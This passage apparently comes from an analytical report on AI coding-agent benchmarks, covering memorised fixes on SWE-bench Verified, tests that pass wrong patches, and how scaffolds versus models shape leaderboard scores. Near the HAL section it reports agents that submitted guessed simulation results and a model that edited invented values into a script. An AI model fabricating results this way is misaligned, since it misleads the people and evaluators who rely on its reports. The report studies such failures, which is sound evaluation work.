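A model might have memorized a fix and still solve the task by reading the code. OpenAI reports one run in which memory clearly contributed. The tests for a Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and then predicted that hidden tests would check for the new behaviour. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

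To estimate the effect across the benchmark, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories. Their software renamed Django's files, classes and functions, so that `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, and translated the agent's commands back to the original names before running them. It also reworded the issues, reordered functions and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. The bug and the tests stayed the same. All the models ran in mini-swe-agent, a very simple scaffold.

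| Model | Solved, original (%) | Solved, disguised (%) | Average actions, original | Average actions, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 51.0 | 92.4 |

Gemini's drop is the largest partly because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other models, the new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. In the two models whose actions the researchers analysed in detail, over 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

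New names could make any repository harder to work on, whether or not the model remembers it, because a replacement like `LedgerSuite` doesn't describe what the class does as `QuerySet` did. Chen and colleagues checked for this by disguising 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise, but a loss in proportion to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of actions is stronger evidence, since it rose by 8% on the new tasks and by 76% on Verified. Most of the extra exploration on Verified therefore probably comes from losing familiar names.

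The models may still have lost general knowledge of Django rather than memory of particular fixes. That knowledge would be useful to a developer who works on Django. It makes the score misleading only for people whose code the model has never seen.

### Tests that accept wrong patches and reject right ones

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, offer a checklist built around task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, so a remembered fix violates it. Outcome validity means that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. A wrong patch that passes the tests violates this condition, so the checklist includes having people verify the tests and measuring how much of the code the tests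 exercise. Seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed had problems with outcome validity.

Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct patch, and they report that weak tests left 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. *SWE-ABS*, a newer study, suggests a bigger problem. Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Stronger tests can also reject correct patches, so the true share of wrong patches may be somewhat lower.

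Some SWE-bench tests are too strict. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue doesn't include that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the issue describes one bug but the tests cover three. These flaws lower the scores of agents that solve the stated problem. They also favor models that have memorized the original fix, because those models can use the name the tests expect.

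A project may reject even a patch that works. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 gold patches, without being told which came from an AI. They accepted only 68% of the gold patches, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the agents against that baseline. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug.

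METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench's tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only 1 of 27 issues. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 struggled with, and its engineers judged the tests rather than individual patches. A test that would reject some correct patches can still correctly reject an incorrect one.

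### Current scores and newer benchmarks

In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own documents. These scores are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, in which engineers found about 82 tasks with serious flaws and judged them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A model that solves 95% of the 500 tasks fails only 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of those 82. Models may sometimes guess what a hidden test requires, and OpenAI's engineers may have been too pessimistic, but a model that remembered the original fix could also pass such a test easily.

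OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. Frontier models' scores on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after a later audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. The engineers judged that for 9.4% of all the tasks, the main problem was tests that let incomplete fixes through.

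Datacurve's DeepSWE tries to prevent models from benefiting from memorized solutions. People wrote its 113 problems and tests from scratch for real repositories, instead of adapting existing code changes. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro, and that the agent gets a much shorter description. It also reports that GPT-5.5 leads on DeepSWE with 70%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 58%. On Pro, Opus 4.8 led with 69.2%, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Memorization could account for some of this reversal, but so could the scaffolds or the different kind of work.

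ProgramBench gives the agent a finished program that it can run, along with the documentation, and asks it to write a program that behaves the same way. The agent has to learn from what the program does when it runs, rather than find a faulty file, so the benchmark is closer to a test of tool-grounded control. Memory may still help, because the 200 programs include well-known ones such as the video tool ffmpeg, whose source code is public. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi lists much higher figures for later models, such as 84–93% for Mythos 5, but these are probably the average share of tests passed, so they aren't comparable.

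Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work than SWE-bench, such as building software or configuring a server, and measures more kinds of tool use. Like SWE-bench, it uses tests that check only the end result. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Other new benchmarks assess code quality or use unfamiliar code. Senior SWE-Bench has a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which also takes design into account. Ehrenberg's *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate, 56.8%, but a tasteful rate of only 15.9%. Fable 5 scored 46.5% and 29.1%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades whether a patch is good enough to merge, and its best result in October was 45.5%, for Claude Opus 5.5. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private company code that models are unlikely to have seen. Claude Fable 5.1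 came first with 38.8%, though on only ten tasks. These tasks are harder than fixing a small bug in Django, so unfamiliar code alone can't explain the low scores.

### Memory compared with guessing

Models can earn points from memory on SWE-bench, as they can by guessing on AssistantBench, without the investigation the task was meant to require. Memory seems to contribute less to SWE-bench scores than guessing does to AssistantBench scores. Closed-book answers supplied more than half of the best GPT-4-Turbo score on AssistantBench. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the four models solved between 8% and 25% fewer tasks when the repositories were disguised, and some of that drop occurred because the models could no longer use their general knowledge of the projects. The comparison is loose, because none of these studies ran SWE-bench's tests on patches that a model had written entirely from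 memory.

Much of the difference comes from grading. AssistantBench gives partial credit for nearly correct answers, but a nearly correct patch usually fails SWE-bench's tests. An agent that vaguely remembers a fix can use that memory to decide where to look, but it must still produce code that runs.

Memory is harder to detect than guessing. Guesses on AssistantBench are often wrong, so they lower an agent's precision, but a remembered patch is correct and looks the same as one the agent worked out by reading and running the code. A team therefore learns little from that success about how the agent will handle a new bug in the team's own software.

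## SWE-bench again: the same model with more or less orchestration

Another way to analyze a SWE-bench score is to keep the model the same and change the scaffold, the software around it. Several groups have published pairs of scores from such comparisons. The gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds hasn't shrunk steadily, and it is still large on some other benchmarks, although the best-known pairs suggest that strong models need less and less help from the scaffold. A very simple scaffold is now enough to score above 95% on SWE-bench Verified.

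### How SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent run a task

SWE-agent, built in 2024 by the team behind SWE-bench, gives the model custom commands for working with a repository. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), its designers showed that the design of these commands affects how well the agent does. Anthropic based its own scaffold for testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-agent's framework. Anthropic's scaffold has a prompt, a command-line tool and an edit tool. In one typical run, the model looked through the repository, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, changed the code, reran the script, and submitted its patch after 12 steps.

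The same team later released mini-SWE-agent, whose core loop is about 100 lines long. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes how the model writes a reply containing a shell command, and the scaffold extracts and runs the command, then returns the output to the model. This repeats until the task is complete. The only tool is bash, a standard command line.

The Django username bug from the previous section shows the difference. The human fix changed the ending of two identical patterns. In mini-SWE-agent, the model can change both with one search-and-replace command. Anthropic's edit tool prevents careless edits by replacing text only if it occurs exactly once in the file. A request that quotes just the pattern would therefore return an error, and the model would need an extra step to add a neighbouring line that identifies which pattern it means.

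Agentless, another scaffold for SWE-bench, takes far more decisions away from the model, as the table shows.

| Decision | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with Anthropic's tools | Agentless |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do next | the model | the model, with a suggested approach in the prompt | fixed order: find the fault, repair it, validate the repair |
| How to edit a file | any shell command | a tool that refuses ambiguous replacements | a set repair stage |
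| When to stop | the model | the model, unless it fills its 200,000-token context | the end of the pipeline |

Mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent with these tools both let the model decide the order of the work. Anthropic says it wanted to give "as much control as possible to the language model itself". A gap between the two agents' scores therefore reflects tool design more than orchestration. Both are much simpler than the most elaborate scaffolds available. Rombaut examined the source code of 13 coding scaffolds and found that each had between 0 and 37 tools, and that their control structures ranged from fixed pipelines to tree searches over many candidate patches.

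### Checking the two best-known pairs

Guo and colleagues collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, 63.2% with SWE-agent plus tools, and 63.7% with Anthropic's own scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro solved 74.2% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% with Google's scaffold. Compared with mini-SWE-agent, the developer's scaffold added 10.9 points for the older model and 2.0 for the newer one. Guo and colleagues warn that these are not controlled comparisons, and both look less reliable when the scores are traced to their sources.

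Anthropic's 63.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers 489 tasks instead of 500, as Epoch AI points out. This matters little, because the score would still have been 62.3% if the model had failed all 11 missing tasks. A bigger problem is that Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* advertises 70.3% for the same model, which would make the gap 17.5 points. The 63.2% may also not be independent evidence. In Guo and colleagues' table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 49.0% with SWE-agent plus tools, the same score Anthropic reports for the scaffold it built on SWE-agent. The 63.2% and the 63.7% could therefore come from closely related software, although Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* says that Anthropic obtained the 63.7% without its earlier custom scaffold.

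The gap for Gemini 3 Pro depends on who ran the simple scaffold. The testing company Vals AI got 76.4% with mini-SWE-agent, slightly more than Google reported with its own scaffold. Two runs of the same model in nominally the same scaffold differ by 2.2 points, which is more than the gap between that scaffold and Google's. Different versions of mini-SWE-agent could be one reason. The SWE-bench team warns that scores from releases 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable, because the older releases extract commands from the model's text and the newer ones use its tool-calling interface.

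A high score with mini-SWE-agent also leaves fewer failures for another scaffold to recover. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 47.2% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, and Anthropic's scaffold recovered about 23% of those failures. If Google's scaffold had recovered the same share of Gemini's failures, it would have added only 6 points. So more than half of the apparent fall in the gap, from 10.9 points to 2.0, would have occurred even if scaffolds had remained just as useful.

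### Newer pairs

The table adds later models in rough order of release. The newer mini-SWE-agent scores come from Vals AI, and most of the developers' newer scores come from Steel.dev's leaderboard. Codesota's *SWE-bench* supplies the 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Developer's reported score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.7 | 10.9 |
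| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 76.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 4.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2 | 80.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.4 | 79.6 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0 | 87.6 | 5.6 |

The gap was largest for the two oldest models, but there has been no clear trend since. Some of the gap comes from developers choosing favourable settings for their own models rather than from scaffolds. Keenable notes that Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.6 is an average over 25 trials with a modified prompt.

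Scores that one tester produced with several scaffolds are more informative. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* reproduces a set from February 2026. Replacing mini-SWE-agent with SWE-agent raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68.4% to 76.0%, but Claude Opus 4.5 only from 77.8% to 78.2%. This fits the idea that stronger models need less help, but Qwen3-Coder-Next fits it less well. It gained nothing from the change, scoring 71.1% with mini-SWE-agent and 70.6% with SWE-agent, although it was weaker than Sonnet 4.5 in the fuller scaffold, so a model's training may matter as much as its strength.

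In Vals AI's tests, the commercial scaffolds did worse than mini-SWE-agent's simple loop. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% with Factory. However, Opus 4.8 spent over nine minutes per task in mini-SWE-agent and about two in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 spent about seven in mini-SWE-agent and less than two in Codex. Claude Code and Codex may have stopped earlier or run the models at a lower reasoning setting. They also cost half as much or less per task. Factory took almost as long as mini-SWE-agent but still scored 6.4 points lower.

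SWE-bench Verified is no longer much use for measuring how orchestration changes a model's score. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent in Vals AI's last update, in September 2026, so even a perfect scaffold could add only 3 points. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses that harder benchmark to compare Codex with Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with Terminus-2 and 54.7% with Codex, while the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano rose from 37.4% to 52.1%. The older GPT-5 scored 25 points higher with Codex. Among these GPT models, the stronger and newer ones gained less. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with Terminus-2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported.

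### The case that extra orchestration is unnecessary

SWE-agent's developers hold a version of this view. They write that in 2024 they put a lot of emphasis on tools and special interfaces, but that a year later, with more capable models, much of this was no longer needed for a useful agent.

With GPT-4o, the fixed pipeline Agentless solved 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-agent, which let the model choose its own steps, solved 23.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.8% with Agentless and 49.0% with SWE-agent and Anthropic's tools. The gap shrank from 15.6 points to 1.8 partly because the tools were better, but the newer model also seems able to make on its own most of the decisions that were built into the pipeline for GPT-4o.

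A scaffold can also lower scores on tasks that need no exploration. Shibaev and colleagues asked models to write a missing method in Django, either with the whole file in the prompt or through SWE-agent, where the model had to open the file itself and had 10 steps. With SWE-agent, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score fell from 64.1% to 8.6%, and that of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a version trained on recorded agent runs, fell from 66.6% to 39.6%. Running out of steps probably caused most of the failures. With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B recovered to 63.5%, which was still no better than its score with the whole file in the prompt.

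Two studies from 2026 argue more directly that added orchestration is harmful.

*ChromaFlow* (Mittal, 2026) tests an agent of the same name on the 53 validation tasks in GAIA's Level 1. GAIA's questions require web search, file reading and a short final answer, and are scored by the share of answers that match the reference. The agent has a planner that chooses tools and sets a budget for each task. The original version got 29 of the 53 tasks right, and a version with more planning and error recovery got 27. The second version's logs contained 141 error traces, up from 62, and 282 mentions of tool failures, up from 170. Its estimated cost was 17% higher.

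The drop in accuracy is weak evidence of harm. The new version failed six tasks that the old one had solved and solved four that the old one hadn't. If the change had made no difference and chance decided each of those ten tasks, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in four. Mittal claims only a failure to improve, and a later run with stricter controls, including a fixed search provider, got 30 right. The increase in errors is more informative because it suggests how extra orchestration can waste effort. If a search service is down, retrying it five times takes time and money and gives the model no new information.

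In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison. They wrote flowcharts for three customer-service procedures: travel booking (14 steps), Zoom support (14 steps) and insurance claims (55 steps). In one condition, LangGraph, a widely used orchestration framework, kept track of the current step and gave the model only that step's instructions. At each branching point, it made an extra call to the model to choose the next step. In the other condition, the model had the entire flowchart in its prompt and followed it without LangGraph. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent in both conditions, and another Claude model played the customer. They ran 200 conversations per procedure in each condition.

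Claude Sonnet then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on task success, accuracy about what the customer had said, consistency, handling of surprises, and naturalness. Dennis and colleagues counted a conversation as failed if it scored 3 or lower on task success. Because Claude's ratings might be biased toward its own unconstrained prose, they also had GPT-4.1 rate all 1,200 conversations.

| | Travel | Zoom | Insurance |
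|---|---|---|---|
| Failed conversations with LangGraph (%) | 24.0 | 9.0 | 17.0 |
| Failed conversations with one prompt (%) | 11.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Lead of one prompt in task success, Claude as judge | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| The same, GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Lead of one prompt in naturalness, Claude as judge | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| The same, GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

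The single prompt won all 15 comparisons with Claude as judge and 11 with GPT-4.1, and LangGraph had no statistically significant wins. The single prompt cost 30–40% more per conversation because every call included the whole flowchart.

The model still had to orchestrate in the single-prompt condition by deciding which step came next, and it apparently did so better than LangGraph's separate routing calls. That supports the view that models are absorbing orchestration. But the two conditions also differed in what information the model had. An agent that receives one step's instructions at a time can't prepare for later steps, however the routing is done. A third condition, in which LangGraph chose the step but the model also had the full flowchart, would have shown how much of the harm came from the routing and how much from the missing information.

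### Whether the judges measured control or fluency

The judges disagreed most consistently on naturalness, which measures fluency. Claude gave the single-prompt conversations essentially perfect marks, while GPT-4.1's scores showed almost no difference between the setups. The leads in task success, accuracy and consistency held under both judges. These three criteria partly reflect orchestration, since an agent should lose marks for repeating a question or skipping a phase of an insurance claim.

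They provide almost no evidence about tool-grounded control, because the agents had no tools. The travel agent never searched for a flight, and there was no booking system to check for a reservation. A judge who reads only the conversation can check that the agent reached the last step of the flowchart, but not that it took any action outside the conversation.

An example from the paper's appendix shows the problem. A customer's microphone doesn't work in Zoom. The single-prompt agent suggests checking the browser's permission in the Mac's settings, and the simulated customer replies that this was the cause. The LangGraph agent suggests the same check, but the customer says that the browser already has permission. The conversation goes on without a solution and gets a 3 for task success. Dennis and colleagues blame the LangGraph agent for never identifying the permission as the cause, though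 it had suggested checking it. The scenario didn't specify what was wrong with the microphone, so the simulated customer made up a different answer each time.

Luck of this kind should mostly even out over 200 conversations, so it probably doesn't explain LangGraph's higher failure rate. But it does mean that a conversation can count as "successful" even if the agent didn't diagnose a fault. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the study used simulated users and no tools. They also limit their conclusion to strong models following a known procedure, and say orchestration may still help with external systems, open-ended work or smaller models.

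### Where the scaffold still mattered

Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard shows large gaps between scaffolds even for recent models. Guo and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in a scaffold called TongAgents. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in Meta-Harness. Teams choose their own settings for the leaderboard and may have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark, so not all of these gains would carry over to other work. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with mini-SWE-agent was within 2 points of a reported 80.6%. A model that needs little orchestration on SWE-bench may still benefit greatly from it on other tasks.

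In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven agent benchmarks into one shared scaffold and kept each benchmark's own success criteria. They tested 15 models in more than 400,000 runs, then compared some of the results with scores published for the original scaffolds.

Scores changed a lot in both directions. On a database task, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, apparently because the original scaffold required a text format that it often got wrong. On the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o had led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0%, but in the shared scaffold GPT-3.5-Turbo led by 55.7% to 28.7%. GPT-3.5-Turbo is unlikely to have been the better customer-service agent. The researchers' reading of the logs suggests that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. A shared scaffold can therefore suit some models much better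 than others.

Each agent could take at most 20 steps, and hitting that limit accounted for about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures. The model's score fell by 11 to 36 points across the three parts of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Some of that loss may come from the step limit rather than from how the model handled the shared tools.

For two benchmarks that involve web research, Zhu and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the scaffold from those of the environment. They compared the original scores with runs in the shared scaffold, both on the live web and on saved copies of web pages.

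| Benchmark and model | Original scaffold, live web (%) | Shared scaffold, live web (%) | Shared scaffold, saved pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5 | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| BFCL Web Search, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| MultiAgentBench Research, Llama-3.1-70B | 80.8 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| MultiAgentBench Research, GPT-4o-mini | 84.1 | 30.6 | 68.3 |

Changing the scaffold barely affected Qwen3's score but lowered Llama's and GPT-4o-mini's by over 50 points each. Every model scored higher on saved pages than on the live web, two of them by more than 30 points. Some live pages had disappeared, some sites blocked the agent, and others returned so much advertising that it used up the token budget. Counting these cases as model failures would lower a model's score because of problems with the websites.

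Zhu and colleagues say that the difference between live and saved pages is not a causal estimate of the effect of the web's instability. They built the saved collection from the benchmarks' official reference sources and checked it by hand, so finding the right page was probably easier as well as more reliable. The drop on MultiAgentBench may also have more than one cause, because the shared scaffold replaced that benchmark's prompts, tool format and method of coordinating multiple agents all at once. The team used Gemini 3 Flash wherever a benchmark needed a language model as judge, and it may mark more strictly than the original judge.

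### What a scaffold swap can isolate

Swapping the scaffold around the same model measures the scaffold's share of orchestration if the two runs differ only in whether the model or the scaffold chooses the next step. Most published pairs also change the tools, prompts and time limits, so their score differences reflect the combined effect of all these changes.

Changing the amount of orchestration around a model doesn't separate the abilities inside it. Vals AI uses mini-SWE-agent for every model to put the burden on the model. It says that differences in tool use then reflect "command-line fluency and problem-solving strategy", so its scores still mix these two abilities.

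Memorization can even make a model seem to need less orchestration. Suppose a model has memorized the fixes for 60 of 100 tasks and solves those in any scaffold. It solves half of the other 40 in a simple scaffold and 70% in a fuller one, so it scores 80 and 88. A later model has memorized 80 fixes but solves the remaining tasks at the same rates, so it scores 90 and 94. The gap between scaffolds has shrunk from 8 points to 4, although the model is no better at orchestration.

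The previous section gave reasons to think that models remember a good deal about SWE-bench Verified, which may explain some of the narrowing there. Researchers could test this directly by running each model in both a simple and a fuller scaffold on the disguised repositories that Chen and colleagues built. Chen and colleagues used only mini-SWE-agent in their own experiment.

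## How much of a ranking belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold

Most of the score pairs in the previous section were not controlled comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues avoided much of this problem with the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) by running the same models through one testing system and, on several benchmarks, in two scaffolds. In October 2026, Hardy and colleagues used a larger version of the same data to estimate how much of a ranking reflects the models and how much reflects the software around them. They found that current leaderboards rank complete agents very consistently but often rank the underlying models poorly. The finding about models is well supported on some benchmarks but is based on very little data on others.

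### The leaderboard's design

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed 30 agent benchmarks and chose nine. Three involve the web (AssistantBench, GAIA and Online Mind2Web), and three involve scientific work (CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench and SciCode). Two involve programming (USACO, a set of competition problems, and SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified), and τ-bench Airline tests customer service. The team tested nine models, three of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of twelve configurations. The 21,730 runs, each a single agent's attempt at one task, cost about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

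Most benchmarks came with a specialised scaffold from earlier work. The team also built a generalist scaffold, which has the same tools on every benchmark, including web search, a Python interpreter, a command line and a file editor. It revises its plan every four steps and stops after 200 steps.

The specialised scaffold outscored the generalist one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The size of the gap depended heavily on the model. In SWE-agent, the specialised scaffold for SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini at low effort both solved 54% of the tasks. In the generalist scaffold, Opus 4.1 solved 42% and o4-mini 6%. From the SWE-agent scores alone, the two models would look equally good at fixing bugs.

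Kapoor and colleagues conclude that generalist scaffolds sacrifice substantial accuracy, but the partial results in their appendix are more mixed. On GAIA, nine configurations ran in both the generalist scaffold and a specialised research scaffold, and six scored higher in the generalist one. On SciCode, which asks for scientific programs, one scaffold prompts the model without giving it tools. With that scaffold, o4-mini at low effort solved 9.2% of the problems for $1.74 in total. The best score with tools was also 9.2%, from o3, and cost $111. Each solved only about six of 65 problems, so the tie is weak evidence about the value of tools, but it is another case where a model without tools matched an agent.

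### Two web scaffolds that reorder the models

The clearest comparison is on Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, such as finding used Audis made before 2015 and sorting them by price. Ten configurations ran in both Browser-Use and SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

| Model | SeeAct (%) | Browser-Use (%) | SeeAct's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 32.0 | 10.3 |
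| o3 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 10.0 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 32.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 31.7 | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3 | 36.3 | −6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7 | 40.0 | −3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high effort | 36.7 | 39.3 | −2.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | 30.3 | 39.3 | −9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3 | 38.3 | −10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7 | 29.0 | −2.3 |

Kapoor and colleagues summarise this as Claude models doing better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct. That is true of every model in the table except GPT-4.1, the only OpenAI model there that doesn't reason at length before answering, so the split could have as much to do with reasoning as with the developer. On 300 tasks, luck could easily produce a gap of 2 or 3 points but is unlikely to explain one of 10.

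The two scaffolds have similar average scores, 33.4% for SeeAct and 32.2% for Browser-Use, but their model rankings are almost unrelated. GPT-5 is first with SeeAct and sixth with Browser-Use, and the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

Costs differ even more than scores. Running the whole benchmark cost $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, about nine times the $171 it cost with GPT-5 in SeeAct, although the two setups differed in accuracy by about two points. This comparison changes both the model and the scaffold. With Sonnet 4 in both scaffolds, Browser-Use still cost more than six times as much as SeeAct and scored 3.3 points higher.

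### Tool errors, recovery and checking

Scores alone don't explain why a model does better in one scaffold than another. Kapoor and colleagues also had GPT-5 search the logs of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks for particular behaviours. The runs came from 36 combinations of model and scaffold.

| Share of runs (%) | SciCode | CORE-Bench Hard | AssistantBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with a tool failure | 97.7 | 89.7 | 32.1 |
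| Successful runs with a tool failure | 100 | 83.9 | 24.5 |
| Success rate with self-correction | 48.3 | 28.8 | 75.6 |
| Success rate without it | 31.4 | 9.7 | 51.6 |
| Success rate with verification | 50.2 | 30.0 | 76.7 |
| Success rate without it | 26.9 | 26.5 | 55.3 |

(On SciCode, a run counts as successful here if it solved any part of a problem. On AssistantBench, a tool failure means repeating the same failed action without changing anything.)

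Almost every run on SciCode and CORE-Bench Hard contained at least one failed tool call, including the successful runs. A measure of tool control that only checked for errors would barely distinguish good runs from bad ones on these benchmarks. An agent's response to an error looks more informative. Runs in which the agent corrected itself were about 1.5 to 3 times as likely to succeed. The paper's summary gives the figure as up to four times, but its detailed results don't support that. Runs in which the agent verified its work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed.

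Both findings are correlations. Easy tasks give an agent more chances to recover and to check its work, and stronger models may do more of both. The definitions also account for some of each correlation. On SciCode, verification means the agent wrote a test that its code passed, and code that passes a sensible test is already more likely to be right. On CORE-Bench Hard, self-correction means the agent found a file after an earlier search for it failed, so the comparison group includes every run in which the agent never found the file. Kapoor and colleagues say that to establish a cause, they would have to save the state of a run at the point of failure, correct the error, and replay the rest, which they could not afford.

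The logs also contained plausible answers that agents had guessed or made up. One CORE-Bench Hard task required running simulations to find which scheduling method used the most energy. The agent couldn't complete the simulations, so it guessed which method would typically use more and submitted that as the result. On another task, DeepSeek V3 couldn't get a script to run and edited invented values into it.

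### Separating the sources of variation

Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 runs from the leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting the same model at two reasoning efforts as two models. They used generalizability theory, a method from psychological and educational testing that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book.

Ranking models on an agent leaderboard is like ranking pupils by their essays, with tasks as the essay questions and scaffolds as the examiners. A pupil's mark depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner. If an examiner is equally harsh to everyone, all the marks fall but the order stays the same. If the examiner dislikes long sentences, pupils who write them drop down the list, and setting more essays for the same examiner won't correct this. Correcting it takes more examiners, which for a leaderboard means testing the models with more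 scaffolds.

The theory divides the differences between scores into variances, one for each source. A larger variance means that the source makes more difference.

| Variance | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Model, V(M) | how much models differ, averaged over tasks and scaffolds |
| Scaffold, V(S) | how much some scaffolds raise or lower every model's score |
| Task, V(T) | how much harder some tasks are for every agent |
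| Model and scaffold, V(MS) | how much particular models suit particular scaffolds |
| Model and task, V(MT) | how much particular models suit particular tasks |
| Scaffold and task, V(ST) | how much particular scaffolds suit particular tasks |
| Remainder, V(R) | luck, and effects specific to one model in one scaffold on one task |

V(M) includes everything a model contributes across all the scaffolds, so this method can't separate control from fluency, and neither can a scaffold swap.

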